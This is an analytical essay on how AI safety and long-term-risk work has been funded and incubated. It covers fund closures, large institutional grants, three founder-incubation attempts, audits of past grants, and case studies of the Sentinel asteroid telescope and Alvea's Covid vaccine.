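The Long-Term Future Fund's history shows that independent funding can be unreliable. According to Manifund, it gave around $5m to $6m a year in 100 to 200 grants until 2024, then only $1.2m in 20 grants in 2025. EA Funds, the organisation that ran it, closed it in August 2026 and opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place. Of the old fund's last $3.7m or so, about $2.8m is for existing applicants and other projects with long-term aims, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new system in which several donors share evaluators. The remaining $0.9m went to the new fund.

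The outgoing managers said the closure was partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. FHI's staff would have recognised the complaint. A group that leaves a university still needs a larger organisation to hold its money and accept legal responsibility for it, and that organisation may be just as cautious.

The Transformative AI Fund has one full-time employee and still supports individuals and early projects, but it concentrates on AI. It had not published any of its grants by 1 November. BlueDot has taken over much of the work of helping newcomers. By 1 November it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15m, an average of about $7,200, nearly all of them in 2026.

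Applicants therefore have more places to apply than they did in 2024, but fewer independent donors than the list suggests. Coefficient has given BlueDot $25.6m. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main backer, is also putting money into Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If he changed his mind about a kind of research, several apparently separate funders could drop it together. Exceptions include the German investor Jan Beckers, who committed €50m in September 2026 to a fund for individuals and new organisations.

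### A large institute outside the universities

Coefficient's $160m grant to Resolution, its largest ever for AI safety, is an attempt to get the benefits of an institute without a university. Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, is meant to expand rigorous research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Coefficient says it wants to bet heavily from the start when it has great confidence in a team, and that it is moving quickly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years.

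The grant is about nine times as large as the one that FHI couldn't spend. A nonprofit can decide whom to hire and what to pay, so it should be able to use the money much sooner. It can also give researchers mentors, steady jobs and colleagues who will check their work, all of which they lack when they live from grant to grant. The merger with Timaeus gave the nonprofit an existing research group, so it didn't have to recruit everyone itself.

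At the Long-Term Future Fund's rate of $100,000 a year, $160m would pay for 1,600 researcher-years of independent work. That exaggerates what Coefficient gave up, because there aren't nearly enough good applicants and experiments on large AI models cost far more than a stipend. But it indicates how much now depends on one leadership team's judgement. If Resolution chooses the wrong approach, many researchers may follow it, whereas independent grantees would probably have made different mistakes from one another.

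Resolution will also need more money eventually, and few donors other than Coefficient could replace a grant of that size. Coefficient's announcement doesn't give the grant's duration, so outsiders can't tell from it how soon Resolution will need more. FHI at least had a university that might have kept it going after a donor left, though the university eventually closed it.

Donors can also let someone else choose between institutions. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* programme has $12m from Open Philanthropy for both academics and independent researchers. It has too few staff to assess open applications, so it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong record. All four grantees it lists are at universities, including Berkeley and ETH Zurich. That may reflect where the best proposals came from. But nominators tend to know people with university posts, so newcomers could be at a disadvantage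 even though they are eligible.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a larger pool called the Alignment Project, which has over £27m from backers including Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. With so many backers, one can leave without ending the programme. However, some of them sell the systems that the research may find unsafe, and nobody has published how much each one gave. The amounts matter to researchers deciding whether to rely on this money, because a fund that gets most of its budget from AI companies is more exposed to their displeasure than one that gets a tenth of it from them.

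## Whether there are enough founders and ready ideas

A new institute outside a university, like a new charity or company, needs someone able to run it, a plan clear enough to start on, and a funder willing to back both. A shortage of any of these could be behind complaints that too few organisations get started. If capable founders are waiting for money, larger grants will produce more organisations. If nobody has worked out what the organisations should do, much of the extra money will pay founders to look for a plan. If capable founders are rare, the money will go to less capable ones or stay unspent.

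Between 2020 and 2025, three groups tried to create organisations of this kind and published enough about their work to show where each had difficulty.

### The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project

Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project from April 2020 to May 2021 with money from Open Philanthropy. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now. They wanted more people to start organisations with that aim, including organisations that would recruit others to the cause. The project used about $300,000 and the equivalent of two people working full-time for a year.

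The team began with a survey in June 2020. More than 250 people who saw themselves as possible founders replied, but fewer than 25 of them had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and work on the long-term future. The latter required only about one or two years in a relevant field such as AI safety or biosecurity. The team had publicised the survey only moderately and suspected that it had missed many people. Forty interviews in early 2021 gave a similar estimate, of one to three dozen people, but most of the interviewees came from the survey, so the interviews did little to confirm its results independently.

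Survey respondents often said they needed money or time. Most interviewees said money wasn't the obstacle, though some didn't know how to reach funders. More often they lacked good advisers and a structure to work in.

In autumn 2020, ten people joined a part-time fellowship that lasted ten weeks. They arrived without fixed ideas and received weekly coaching, introductions to advisers and lessons on how to find and test an idea. The fellowship cost about $80,000, including $30,000 in stipends, and took some 1,300 hours of staff and advisers' time. One person dropped out and the other nine formed seven groups, five of them with a single member. Each group could seek up to $100,000 from a panel of four funders and advisers. Two groups didn't apply and the panel rejected two more, which left three:

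- Josh Jacobson accepted $53,000 for six months, with the same again if the work went well. He was to research physical ways to protect people and make them more productive, including cleaner air and preparations for nuclear war.
- A team that wanted to recruit people to effective altruism, partly through books, was offered $30,000 for three months, more than it had requested. Its members expected to decline because other work would do more for their careers.
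- The panel invited one person to apply for $16,000 towards a change of career, as a way of discouraging the original idea. That person found a job instead.

The only grant a fellow took up was for research, although Jacobson planned to help people carry out the best measures he found. The panel had more than $300,000 available but initially offered only $99,000. It held back because it didn't fully trust the fellows to make their ideas work alone, and it preferred short grants with frequent checks. The staff later admitted that their enthusiasm for the fellows had kept them from questioning the limits of the fellows' expertise.

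In spring 2021 the team tried starting from ideas instead. It took 15 from existing lists, most of which described each idea in one sentence to a few paragraphs. For each idea, the staff looked for a patron (a respected person who would advise on it) and then for a founder. Four-fifths of the possible patrons they approached were interested. They contacted 50 potential founders, of whom 45 replied and about 12 applied, which suggests plenty of people would consider running a project based on someone else's idea.

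Even so, only one of the 15 ideas reached the stage where a patron assessed possible founders. Some patrons lost enthusiasm, 22% of them while discussing the details. Other ideas needed more development, or more support than the staff could promise because their own project might soon end. The team decided that a few ideas should wait several years and that others needed a research project first. This gives some support to Bostrom's worry about plans that fail on inspection, and a few conversations were enough to find the problems.

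Leung also advised three existing organisations. They valued her help, but she thought it had mostly brought forward discussions they would have had anyway. The team concluded that an incubator should focus on starting new organisations, because the most promising existing ones could usually find support.

The project closed mainly because its own three founders didn't continue. One left in autumn 2020 for a job that seemed more valuable, another decided to go to graduate school, and the third didn't want to continue alone. One of them also doubted the programme's value. The staff acknowledged that some or all of them might have stayed if the work had looked more promising, but the closure is weak evidence about how many founders the field could have produced.

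Afterwards, the three still thought somebody should run incubators for this kind of work, although they disagreed about how promising it was. They recommended several specialised programmes instead of one general one, each led by people who knew the field and had started organisations before. They weren't sure they had been the right team. One model they liked was a "foundry", which develops ideas within a single field and then launches organisations to carry them out.

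They opposed copying Y Combinator. They estimated that there were hundreds of potential founders, compared with tens of thousands in technology, and fewer than 20 existing start-ups. They had also found almost no ideas suited to an ordinary start-up founder, who wants a product that can grow quickly and customers who will say what is wrong with it.

### Whether the project was a fair test

An1lam, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the project never fully committed to entrepreneurship and ended up resembling effective altruism's usual activities. If so, its disappointing results are weak evidence of what a more entrepreneurial programme could achieve.

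An1lam saw the lack of experienced founders as a reason to run such a programme, because a field with plenty of them would need one less. Y Combinator's pool of founders had been small when it began, and Bostrom had started FHI without having founded an earlier version of it. An1lam wanted programmes to take risks on junior people, release early versions of their projects quickly, and seek advice from successful entrepreneurs on the edges of effective altruism. The staff had said that research, strategic thinking and forecasting mattered more in this field than finding a product people want, but An1lam thought that list looked suspiciously like what effective altruists already enjoyed doing.

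Leung agreed that a shortage of experienced people was the problem the project had tried to solve. The survey had shown that few people were ready to found something substantial immediately, so the staff now favoured building a community of founders and training people inside a foundry. She said the fellowship had drawn on ordinary start-up methods and had experienced entrepreneurs among its advisers, but she thought few good ideas in this field could follow the usual pattern of finding a product people want and then expanding. An1lam replied that the two of them agreed more than it had first seemed.

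Another commenter explained why experience might matter more here than at Y Combinator. When Dropbox began, nobody was an expert in storing files on the internet, so its founders could become the experts by building the product. Someone who starts a biosecurity organisation needs to know things that other people in the field already know.

An1lam was right that the fellowship was a weak test. Fellows worked an average of 16 hours a week, for a total of 160 hours, or four full-time weeks. In that time they had to find an idea, test it and perhaps choose a partner before they faced the panel. The staff had made the programme part-time to recruit quickly, and said they would almost certainly have considered a full-time version next. The fellowship's poor results do not rule out that a longer programme would do much better.

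The advice to try things quickly is harder to apply, because a policy group may never get plain evidence that it has failed. An1lam suggested SpaceX and fusion start-ups as examples of entrepreneurship for the long term, but their builders can see when a rocket or reactor fails. Bostrom's example is mixed evidence. FHI did important work under him as a first-time founder, but some of his colleagues later blamed his management for its troubles.

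### Rethink Priorities

In 2023 the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities tried something close to the foundry that Leung's team had recommended. Ben Snodin, who led the work, wrote about it at the end of that year as he was stepping back from the role, and described his conclusions as low-confidence impressions.

His team began with about 300 ideas for projects and considered 19 of them seriously. It looked for founders for four and found a team for one. According to Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation*, the criteria included potential impact, cost, risk of harm, how easily someone could run a small trial, and how few people were already doing the work. The effort took about 2.5 years of staff time between April and December, plus about $65,000 in starting funds for the new project.

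That project was meant to help university students who worried about AI prepare for careers in American policy. Rethink Priorities advertised for one full-time founder or two part-time ones. It offered $4,500 to $6,500 a month for full-time work, equivalent to $54,000 to $78,000 a year, but the commitment covered only a pilot.

It chose Coby Joseph, who had started a university nonprofit that raised $300,000 for charity, and Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer who had worked at a legal software start-up. They had never worked together. Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US* records a $25,000 grant for the pilot's expenses, while Rethink Priorities guaranteed up to $50,000 to support the founders for up to four months. Renan Araujo, who made the $25,000 grant as a regrantor, had been on the team that developed the idea and would help oversee the project. He disclosed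 this, but the grant still doesn't show what an independent funder thought of the plan.

Rethink Priorities didn't publish the cost of the staff time. At $100,000 a year, the figure the Long-Term Future Fund used for a researcher, it would have been $250,000, or $315,000 with the starting pot. That is close to what the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project spent. Besides the single outside launch, the team began an AI advocacy project, which it ran itself with a further 0.4 years of staff time. Snodin estimated that five similar people working full-time could launch about two projects a year.

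His team nevertheless stopped looking for outside founders by default. He gave three main reasons:

- Funding was harder to get than he had expected. Funders took longer to decide and set a higher bar. They were also sceptical of incubation itself, partly because they weren't sure that the field most needed new projects or that founders would do well with other people's ideas.
- The team had decided to concentrate on AI, where founders needed specialist knowledge and contacts that it had trouble supplying. Many of its ideas also seemed better suited to an existing organisation than to a new one.
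- The available founders were somewhat weaker than he had expected. For the careers project, few candidates had much knowledge of how people build careers in American policy.

Snodin was least sure about the founders. His team had run only one full search, and it couldn't offer the financial security that might have attracted more experienced people. The team had wanted a programme that would pay a founder for a year to explore an area and then start something, and Rethink Priorities had asked donors for money to hire one such person. He found funding for such programmes very hard to get.

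He also reported that the team spent many hours on projects it eventually judged not good enough, and that at least once it found that a seemingly neglected area was already crowded. Scoring ideas against weighted criteria helped less than he had hoped, because the team knew too little about what each project would involve. He came to think the team should have spent more time learning how experienced people in AI safety saw the problem.

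Joseph and Saxena were due to start in January 2024, but it is unclear what became of their project. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* gives a partial list of projects the organization supported in 2024, and none matches the original description. The project may have closed, left Rethink Priorities or changed its name. The list includes a Vista Institute for AI Policy but does not connect it to the two founders.

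### Catalyze Impact

Catalyze Impact chose people first and let them bring their own ideas. It believed that many capable AI safety researchers couldn't find jobs because existing organisations were expanding too slowly, and that new organisations would give them somewhere to work. Its *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* set out a three-month, $635,000 course for up to 20 people. The course would pair researchers with people who had run projects or companies, and a panel of outside experts would help judge the proposed research.

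By the middle of 2024, Catalyze Impact had raised about $130,000, a fifth of the planned budget and half the $260,000 it had once given as the minimum for a smaller version. It went ahead with an adjusted pilot programme, partly online and partly in London, from November 2024 to February 2025. The final cost isn't public. Catalyze says the pilot drew more than 200 applicants and incubated 11 organisations.

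Ryan Kidd had given Catalyze early funding. He liked the plan because many MATS trainees wanted to start organisations but had no business experience and few contacts who could join them. He warned that there might not be enough high-level research talent to produce many viable organisations at once, and advised a cheap trial first. He was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, and MATS looks more successful when its former trainees found organisations.

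Eleven organisations is a generous count of what the programme created. TamperSec, which is developing a secure box that wipes a secret key if someone tampers with the AI hardware inside, had been working full-time since September 2024 with help from several other supporters. Seven of the 11 had only one founder when Catalyze Impact introduced them, although finding a partner was a main purpose of the programme. Two of those seven founders, Jacques Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta, were both trying to automate AI safety research and later appeared together as co-founders of Coordinal Research. The match was useful, but it may have reduced the number of organisations to 10.

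The first fundraising results were modest. Catalyze Impact's closing report on the pilot named three promising organisations and the amounts they had raised through its network of donors: nearly $190,000 for Luthien, $110,000 for Coordinal and $15,000 for Wiser Human, which models the threats that AI agents could pose. The total, about $315,000, was less than a quarter of the $1.4m that their founders had said they were seeking. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety seed funding network join as a donor or investor* describes $50,000 to $300,000 as enough to help launch an organisation, and Wiser Human had raised less than a third of the lower figure.

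Later figures are more encouraging but less precise. Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, a copy of Catalyze's own programme page from March 2026, puts the total at about 15 organisations and says most have raised six or seven figures. If so, at least eight have raised $100,000 or more. Catalyze originally aimed for 30% of its organisations to raise over $1m within a year, which would mean four of the first 11. The March figures group all amounts from $100,000 to just under $10m, so they can't show whether it met that target. They also don't show how many of the 11 still operate.

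Participants estimated that the course had brought their plans forward by about 11 months on average, and 85% said at the end of the London phase that their time there had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. People who had just spent months on a course and hoped to raise money through its organisers would tend to rate it generously. Catalyze could get better evidence by finding out what happened to the applicants it narrowly rejected.

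The table compares the three attempts but does not rank them, because their methods differed too much. "Unknown" means that no publicly available number settles the question.

| | Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project | Rethink Priorities | Catalyze Impact's first cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | April 2020 to May 2021 | April to December 2023 | November 2024 to February 2025 |
| Starting pool | Over 250 survey replies; 15 ideas for matching | About 300 ideas | Over 200 applicants |
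| Selected | 10 fellows; 1 idea reached assessment of founders | 4 ideas for founder search; 1 pair of founders | Founders of 11 organisations |
| Cost | About $300,000 | 2.5 staff-years and about $65,000; salary cost unknown | $635,000 planned; about $130,000 raised by mid-2024; final cost unknown |
| Launches | 1 funded research project | 1 outside project, plus 1 run by the team | 11 presented, at least 1 of which already existed |
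| Operating in 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Number unknown |

The bottom row is the most important gap, because an incubator can raise its number of launches simply by accepting weaker teams.

### Which shortage the results support

Many people wanted to found something. Hundreds answered the 2020 survey, about a quarter of the possible founders approached in the matching pilot applied, and Catalyze Impact had ten times as many applicants as planned places. But funders lacked people they trusted with an ambitious project. The survey, the panel's small offers to the fellows and Snodin's search all support that conclusion, although the survey missed people, the fellows had little time, and Snodin's team searched properly only once. Catalyze also says that money is available and talented founders are the bottleneck, but it was recruiting founders when it said so.

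The matching pilot is the best evidence for a shortage of developed ideas. Patrons and possible founders were willing, yet 14 of the 15 ideas stalled. Some stalled because the incubator was unsteady, so the pilot probably overstates the shortage. Rethink Priorities had more staff and still found only four of 300 ideas worth a search for founders. Lists of suggested projects are easy to find, but both teams took longer than they expected to turn an entry into a plan.

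The shortage of ready ideas may be impossible to separate from the shortage of founders. Most of the experts Leung's team consulted said that the best idea depended on who was available to carry it out. Someone who has worked on AI security for five years can often see which tool is missing and whether anyone would use it, while a capable manager from another industry needs to be told both. A founder who knows the field can therefore make up for an undeveloped idea. A detailed plan is less likely to make up for a founder's inexperience in the field, because it will need changes that an outsider may not know how to make.

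Funders' reluctance was a bigger obstacle in 2023 and 2024 than in 2020. In 2020, Leung's team had money left over, and its panel was cautious because it doubted particular fellows and feared that some projects could do harm. Snodin faced higher funding bars and longer waits before he had any founders to present. Catalyze raised only a fifth of its planned budget before it had chosen any participants, so donors weren't reacting to weak founders, though they may have doubted Catalyze's own team.

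Donors could also have doubted that the field needed more organisations. When Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program* invited expressions of interest, one commenter agreed that a great world would have many more AI safety organisations, but warned against confusing that with a claim about the effects of starting more. A healthy field might have many organisations because it has many good researchers, in which case founding more organisations wouldn't produce the researchers.

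### What larger budgets change

At the end of 2023, Snodin predicted that funding for AI projects would improve a lot within one or two years. He was right, as the growth of Coefficient's AI budget shows. His first reason for stopping is therefore much weaker now, at least for AI. Small biosecurity or nuclear projects may still face the funding conditions he described, since most of the new money isn't for them.

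The evidence that founders are scarce is also weaker because none of these programmes tested how experienced people would respond to an offer of a good salary for a year or more. Catalyze planned stipends of $2,400 a month plus accommodation, and recognised that a few uncertain months could put off senior people with mortgages and families. Rethink Priorities guaranteed about four months of support, whereas Coefficient's Project Tailwind offers competitive salaries for at least nine months. If experienced people stayed away before because they couldn't afford the risk, more of them should now apply.

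People also stayed away for reasons other than money. The team that turned down $30,000 had been offered more than it requested but preferred other work. When a commenter asked whether offers ten times larger would have changed the fellows' minds, a staff member said they didn't know.

Salaries also can't quickly give people years of experience in both entrepreneurship and long-term risk. Suppose Leung's team was right that there were one to three dozen such people in 2021, and their number has since grown by 25% a year, the rate Kidd gave for AI safety researchers. There would now be about three times as many, or between 37 and 110. If they all left their jobs and worked in pairs, they could lead 18 to 55 new organisations. This estimate is rough, since the survey missed people and the number of entrepreneurs may not have grown as fast as the number of researchers. But many of these people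 already have important jobs in the field, so a funder that wants dozens of new organisations will probably have to pair specialists with experienced managers from outside the field.

More money can help with undeveloped ideas by paying for time to develop them. Nine months of full-time work is about 1,500 hours, compared with the 160 that the average fellow had in 2020. Some founders will discover in that time that their idea is bad. That is useful if they then return the remaining money, but a founder who has just hired three people will find it hard to give the money back.

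Newer incubators have moved towards the narrower programmes that Leung's team recommended. Talos Network is piloting a programme only for organisations that work on frontier AI policy in Europe, a field that it says has too few people and organisations. Catalyze now concentrates on supporting founders individually, with a stipend so that they can work full-time. This should help it tailor advice to each founder, though Leung's team found individual support hard to expand.

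Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 survey. Coefficient could ask the original questions again, and also ask each person what salary and length of contract they would need to leave their present job. Coefficient could then learn how much of the shortage higher pay could remove.

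## What past grants and ventures achieved

Better pay might attract more founders, but a donor would still want to know what people did with past grants. Accounts that include failures are hard to find. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere tried to produce one for the Long-Term Future Fund, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, and was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done so.

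### An audit of 23 small grants

Sempere chose the fund's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, which gave recipients at least two years to produce something. He left out five grants totaling $195,000 because of a possible conflict of interest. The other 23 averaged about $35,000.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As good as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
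| Worse than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Failed | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

If the six grants he couldn't judge all failed, then 11 of the 23 met expectations, or 48%. If all six succeeded, 17 did, or 74%. Treating the five omitted grants the same way widens the range to 39–79%.

Sempere gave a success rate of 30 to 40%, below even the 48%, and didn't show how he got it. The rate depends on what counts as success, how unknown outcomes are treated, and whether one counts grants or dollars.

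| Definition of success | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations, out of all 23 | 26% | 22% |
| Beat expectations, out of the 17 he could judge | 35% | 35% |
| Met or beat expectations, if all unknowns failed | 48% | 41% |
| Met or beat expectations, out of the 17 he could judge | 65% | 63% |
| Met or beat expectations, if all unknowns succeeded | 74% | 76% |

His estimate fits the second row and roughly fits the dollar figure in the third. The grants with unknown outcomes were larger than average, so counting them as failures lowers the success rate more when it is measured in dollars. Sempere was at first inclined to take silence as failure, but when he followed up some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. It therefore seems unlikely that all six unknowns failed.

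He worked quickly and alone, mostly by searching Google and two online forums where people in the field write. This method favours recipients who publish a lot. Someone who spent a grant advising officials in private would leave few traces, however useful the advice.

Two assessments that Sempere published show how much can be learned from such traces. The fund had given Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this as better than expected, but noted that the important question was whether the videos led to more researchers, more donors or some wider change, which was hard to measure. The fund also gave Vyacheslav Matyuhin $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow. Matyuhin said the money had kept it open until 2020, when it began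 to support itself. Sempere rated that as expected, relying mainly on Matyuhin's word.

Sempere's categories also don't measure how much good a grant did. He judged each grant by its own purpose, so a modest conference that went to plan gets the same rating as a new field of research that developed as its backers had hoped. One reader observed that a single grant could have produced 99% of the value and the table would look the same. This helps to explain why people drew opposite lessons from the table. Sempere found the success rate disappointing, though perhaps about right for hits-based giving, while another reader's first thought was that so many successes meant the fund was taking too few risks.

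The audit doesn't compare research with practical projects. Sempere didn't sort the grants by type, and he kept most of his assessments private to spare the recipients, so nobody else can make the comparison. When readers asked, he said that individuals doing research had mostly done visibly well, and that grants for conferences and workshops had generally succeeded. He gave no numbers, and he warned that he might be calling some research plans vague only because they had failed.

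The clearest pattern he reported was that recipients who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to have done significantly better. A donor could respond by funding people only after they have proved themselves through unpaid work, but that would exclude anyone who can't afford to do it.

### Manifund's early grants

In 2026, while raising money for another year of regranting, Manifund described six of its early successes. The programme began in 2023, when Manifund gave 14 regrantors budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each, largely from one anonymous donor's $1.5m.

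Some of the successes began with very little money. One regrantor paid Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on whether AI systems could be conscious, so that he didn't have to spend the time applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2m. ChinaTalk, which covers Chinese technology and politics, ran part-time on $35,000 a year when it received $38,000, and it now has five full-time staff. A grant of $190,000 paid for a set of questions that test AI models for dangerous knowledge. Manifund is less excited about the largest of the six grants, $335,000 for Apollo Research, than about some of the others, because Apollo had already raised $2m elsewhere.

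Together these grants cost about $740,000, a seventh of the $5.2m that Manifund's regrantors have given away. Manifund asked an AI model to rank its grants in hindsight and used six of the top eight. But it links to a public list of everything it has funded, so someone else could repeat Sempere's exercise on the rest.

Successes alone can't show how often a funding programme succeeds. Suppose one funder makes 20 grants and another makes 200, and each has six that turn out very well. The first has succeeded ten times as often, but if both write about their six best grants, the two posts will look much alike. Sempere could have written a similar post for the Long-Term Future Fund by describing only the six grants that beat expectations and leaving out the failures.

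Manifund replies that one success can be large enough to pay for everything. Its *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus, the research group that Manifund's regrantors helped start, as if it were a start-up with shareholders. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from the regrantors. Manifund credits Timaeus with a fifth of the $160m that Resolution received after the two merged. That share is $32m, or 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. At that rate, the $143,000 would have become $7.6m, more than the whole $5.2m.

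The result depends heavily on the assumption that Timaeus deserves a fifth of the credit for Resolution's grant. If it deserves a tenth, the first donors' stake comes to $3.8m and no longer covers the programme's cost. The break-even share of credit is about 14%. Manifund thinks a fifth is conservative, since roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus.

The calculation also gives the first donors credit for money that might have arrived without them. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, an earlier review for Manifund, Richardson judged that Timaeus would probably have found its other early funding anyway, and that the regrants brought it into existence several months sooner. If there was an 80% chance that Timaeus would have reached the same point without the regrants, they should be credited with a fifth of the $7.6m, about $1.5m, plus something for the earlier start. That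 extra credit could be substantial if AI is advancing quickly. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, also believes the regrants helped him win later funding, because other funders could see who was backing the work.

The first grant seems to have met an aim its backers had when they made it, which is much easier to believe than a 53-fold return. It paid for a planned six-month project to find out whether the group's line of research was worth pursuing as a way to make AI safer. Richardson thought it had proved to be, since Timaeus and its collaborators had published numerous papers, but he called his views low-confidence and said he wasn't well placed to judge the research.

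Richardson was also more willing to mention disappointments. Two regrantors gave $9,000 towards Gavin Leech's 2024 review of AI safety research. The review appeared, but it got about half as many reader votes as the previous year's, and a glossy edition for policymakers never came out. One of the regrantors was less enthusiastic about the grant than Richardson was. Details like these would show a donor what an ordinary good grant looks like.

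### The Sentinel telescope

Lists of small grants provide little evidence about large practical projects, and most of the evidence on those comes from single cases. In 2012 the B612 Foundation, a Californian nonprofit led by the former astronaut Ed Lu, announced that it would build a space telescope called Sentinel to find asteroids that might hit the Earth. The Space Review reported that the foundation planned to launch it in 2017 or 2018 and hoped to discover half a million near-Earth objects in five and a half years.

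A 2005 law required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, and NASA expected to miss the deadline. Sentinel would cost an estimated $450m, which B612 planned to raise from donors.

In May 2012 NASA agreed to help B612 with communications and data analysis, but not to fund it. The agreement set dates for a preliminary design review (October 2013), a critical design review (October 2014) and a launch (December 2016). SpaceNews found no sign that B612 had met any of them. On 13 August 2015 NASA gave formal notice that it was ending the agreement, having spent about $200,000 and 500 hours of staff time.

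The project had run short of money long before that. Scientific American's *NASA Drops Partnership with Private Asteroid Hunt* reported that B612 needed $30m to $40m a year. Its tax filings show revenue of about $1.2m in 2012 and $1.6m in 2013, and it spent nearly all of the 2013 revenue on salaries, consultants and other expenses. At the 2013 rate, raising $450m would have taken about 280 years.

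By June 2017 B612 had turned its attention to small asteroids, which are far more numerous than large ones. Lu told SpaceNews that he was now fairly confident other telescopes would find the larger ones, and he described a possible fleet of five to ten small satellites. B612 also set up the Asteroid Institute, which began by funding two postdoctoral researchers at the University of Washington.

The university work led to Sentinel's most visible successor, a program called THOR. Astronomers usually identify a moving asteroid from several images of the same patch of sky on one night. THOR instead tests possible orbits around the Sun and looks for single sightings on different nights that fit one of them, so it can use old images taken for other purposes. Researchers at the university and the Asteroid Institute described the method in 2021. In April 2024, the B612 Foundation announced the result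 of a search that took several weeks on Google's computers, in *Asteroid Institute and Google Cloud Identify 27,500 New Asteroids*.

The 27,500 were strong candidates rather than confirmed discoveries. Most orbit in the main belt between Mars and Jupiter, where they pose no danger to Earth. THOR is a real advance in finding asteroids cheaply, but its results fall far short of half a million near-Earth objects. Its origin is also hard to classify as either research or founding, because a nonprofit that failed to build its product succeeded by paying for university research.

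B612's donors lost little by backing Sentinel, since the money ran out before anyone had built any part of the telescope. They learned that a public appeal modeled on fundraising for a university building could raise only about a twentieth of what the project needed each year. But one appeal by one nonprofit can't show that donors would never pay for a telescope, and a single billionaire could have changed the outcome.

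NASA's alternative to Sentinel was a telescope design called NEOCam, which became the Near-Earth Object Surveyor. SpaceNews reports that NASA's cost estimate rose from between $500m and $600m in 2019 to $1.2bn when it committed to the mission. Dreier (2022), in *NEO Surveyor is confirmed*, says that NASA took more than 15 years to make that commitment. In May 2026 NASA was still assembling and testing the spacecraft, with a launch no earlier than September 2027 (NASA, 2026). The two telescopes aren't identical, but NEO Surveyor's cost suggests that $450m might not have been enough for Sentinel, even if B612 had raised it all.

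Sentinel would have flown about nine years before NASA's telescope. If a donor in 2012 gave it a 5% chance of success, backing it was worth as much as bringing the search forward by about five months. That could be a good use of a few million dollars if the attempt didn't delay NASA's telescope. Mark Sykes, a scientist on the NEOCam team, believed that it had, because NASA had less reason to pay for a telescope while B612 was promising one for free. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the timing is consistent with his view, since NASA chose NEOCam for further study in September 2015, a month after it gave B612 notice.

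A grant to NASA would have made little difference, since $1.2bn is 750 times B612's revenue in 2013. Donors could have paid people to lobby for the agency's telescope, as the Planetary Society did. Dreier, writing for the society, calls the telescope a top priority of its campaigns in recent years, but nobody knows how much sooner NASA acted because of them. Donors could also have funded a university directly. B612's 2013 revenue would have paid 16 researchers $100,000 each to work for a year on software for existing images, and something like THOR might have been developed several years earlier. However, few donors in 2012 would have known to ask for such software.

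### Alvea's vaccine

Alvea got much closer to its goal than B612 did. The company started in late 2021, as the Omicron variant of Covid was spreading, to develop a DNA vaccine as fast as possible. The vaccine was meant to keep at room temperature, making it easier to use in places without freezers. Alvea announced itself in February 2022 as a three-month sprint and assembled a team of 35 in eight weeks.

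Open Philanthropy was a major backer of Alvea. Its *Alvea — DNA Vaccine Platform* records a $5m investment in May 2022, and Good Ventures' *Alvea — Drug Development Acceleration (October 2022)* records another $1.25m. In February 2022 Open Philanthropy had also recommended $4.9m for the Good Forever Foundation, which put most of it into Alvea. Since "most" means more than half, these three decisions brought Alvea between $8.7m and $11.2m.

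Less than six months after it launched, Alvea had its vaccine in a Phase I trial, the first stage of testing in people. In *Alvea's Story, Wins, and Challenges*, co-founder Kyle Fish (2023) called this the fastest that any start-up had gone from founding to a human trial. Other people with industry experience noted that Pfizer and Moderna had taken about two months to get from the virus's genetic sequence to a trial, though both were established companies with their own vaccine technology. They also noted that Alvea had adapted a DNA vaccine that regulators had already approved, and that it applied to South Africa's regulator instead of the American or European one. A former employee who had spent 15 years in the industry still considered the speed exceptional for a mostly inexperienced team.

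Alvea's trial results were much less impressive. *Safety and immunogenicity of DNA omicron booster Alveavax-v1.2* (Schons, Odendahl and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 130 South Africans who had already had the Janssen vaccine. Some received Alvea's vaccine at various doses, and a comparison group received another Janssen shot. Alvea's vaccine caused no serious harm, but antibodies against Omicron BA.2 did not rise significantly in any group.

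The trial is weak evidence that Alvea's vaccine was worse than the existing one, because the comparison group's antibodies didn't rise significantly either. Most participants had probably had Covid already, which may have left less room for a booster to help. The trial was also too small, and of the wrong kind, to show whether the vaccine prevented illness. It did give Alvea enough information to stop, and the team published the full data.

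Fish gives two other reasons for dropping the vaccine. New variants were arriving at shorter intervals, and regulators had begun to approve updated versions of existing mRNA vaccines more quickly, which made it harder for a newcomer to compete. Alvea then tried to develop an inhaled vaccine that would work against many variants, and aimed to apply for a trial in about four months. Two of the vaccine's three core technologies looked promising in early experiments, but all three needed more work before anyone could test it in people.

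Around then, philanthropic money for such projects and venture capital for young biotechnology companies became scarce. Alvea cut its spending and offered to speed up other companies' drugs. It was gaining some customers, but its executives decided that the likely profits were too small and that the route to reducing the risk of a catastrophic pandemic was too long and uncertain. In 2023 they closed the company and returned its remaining money to investors.

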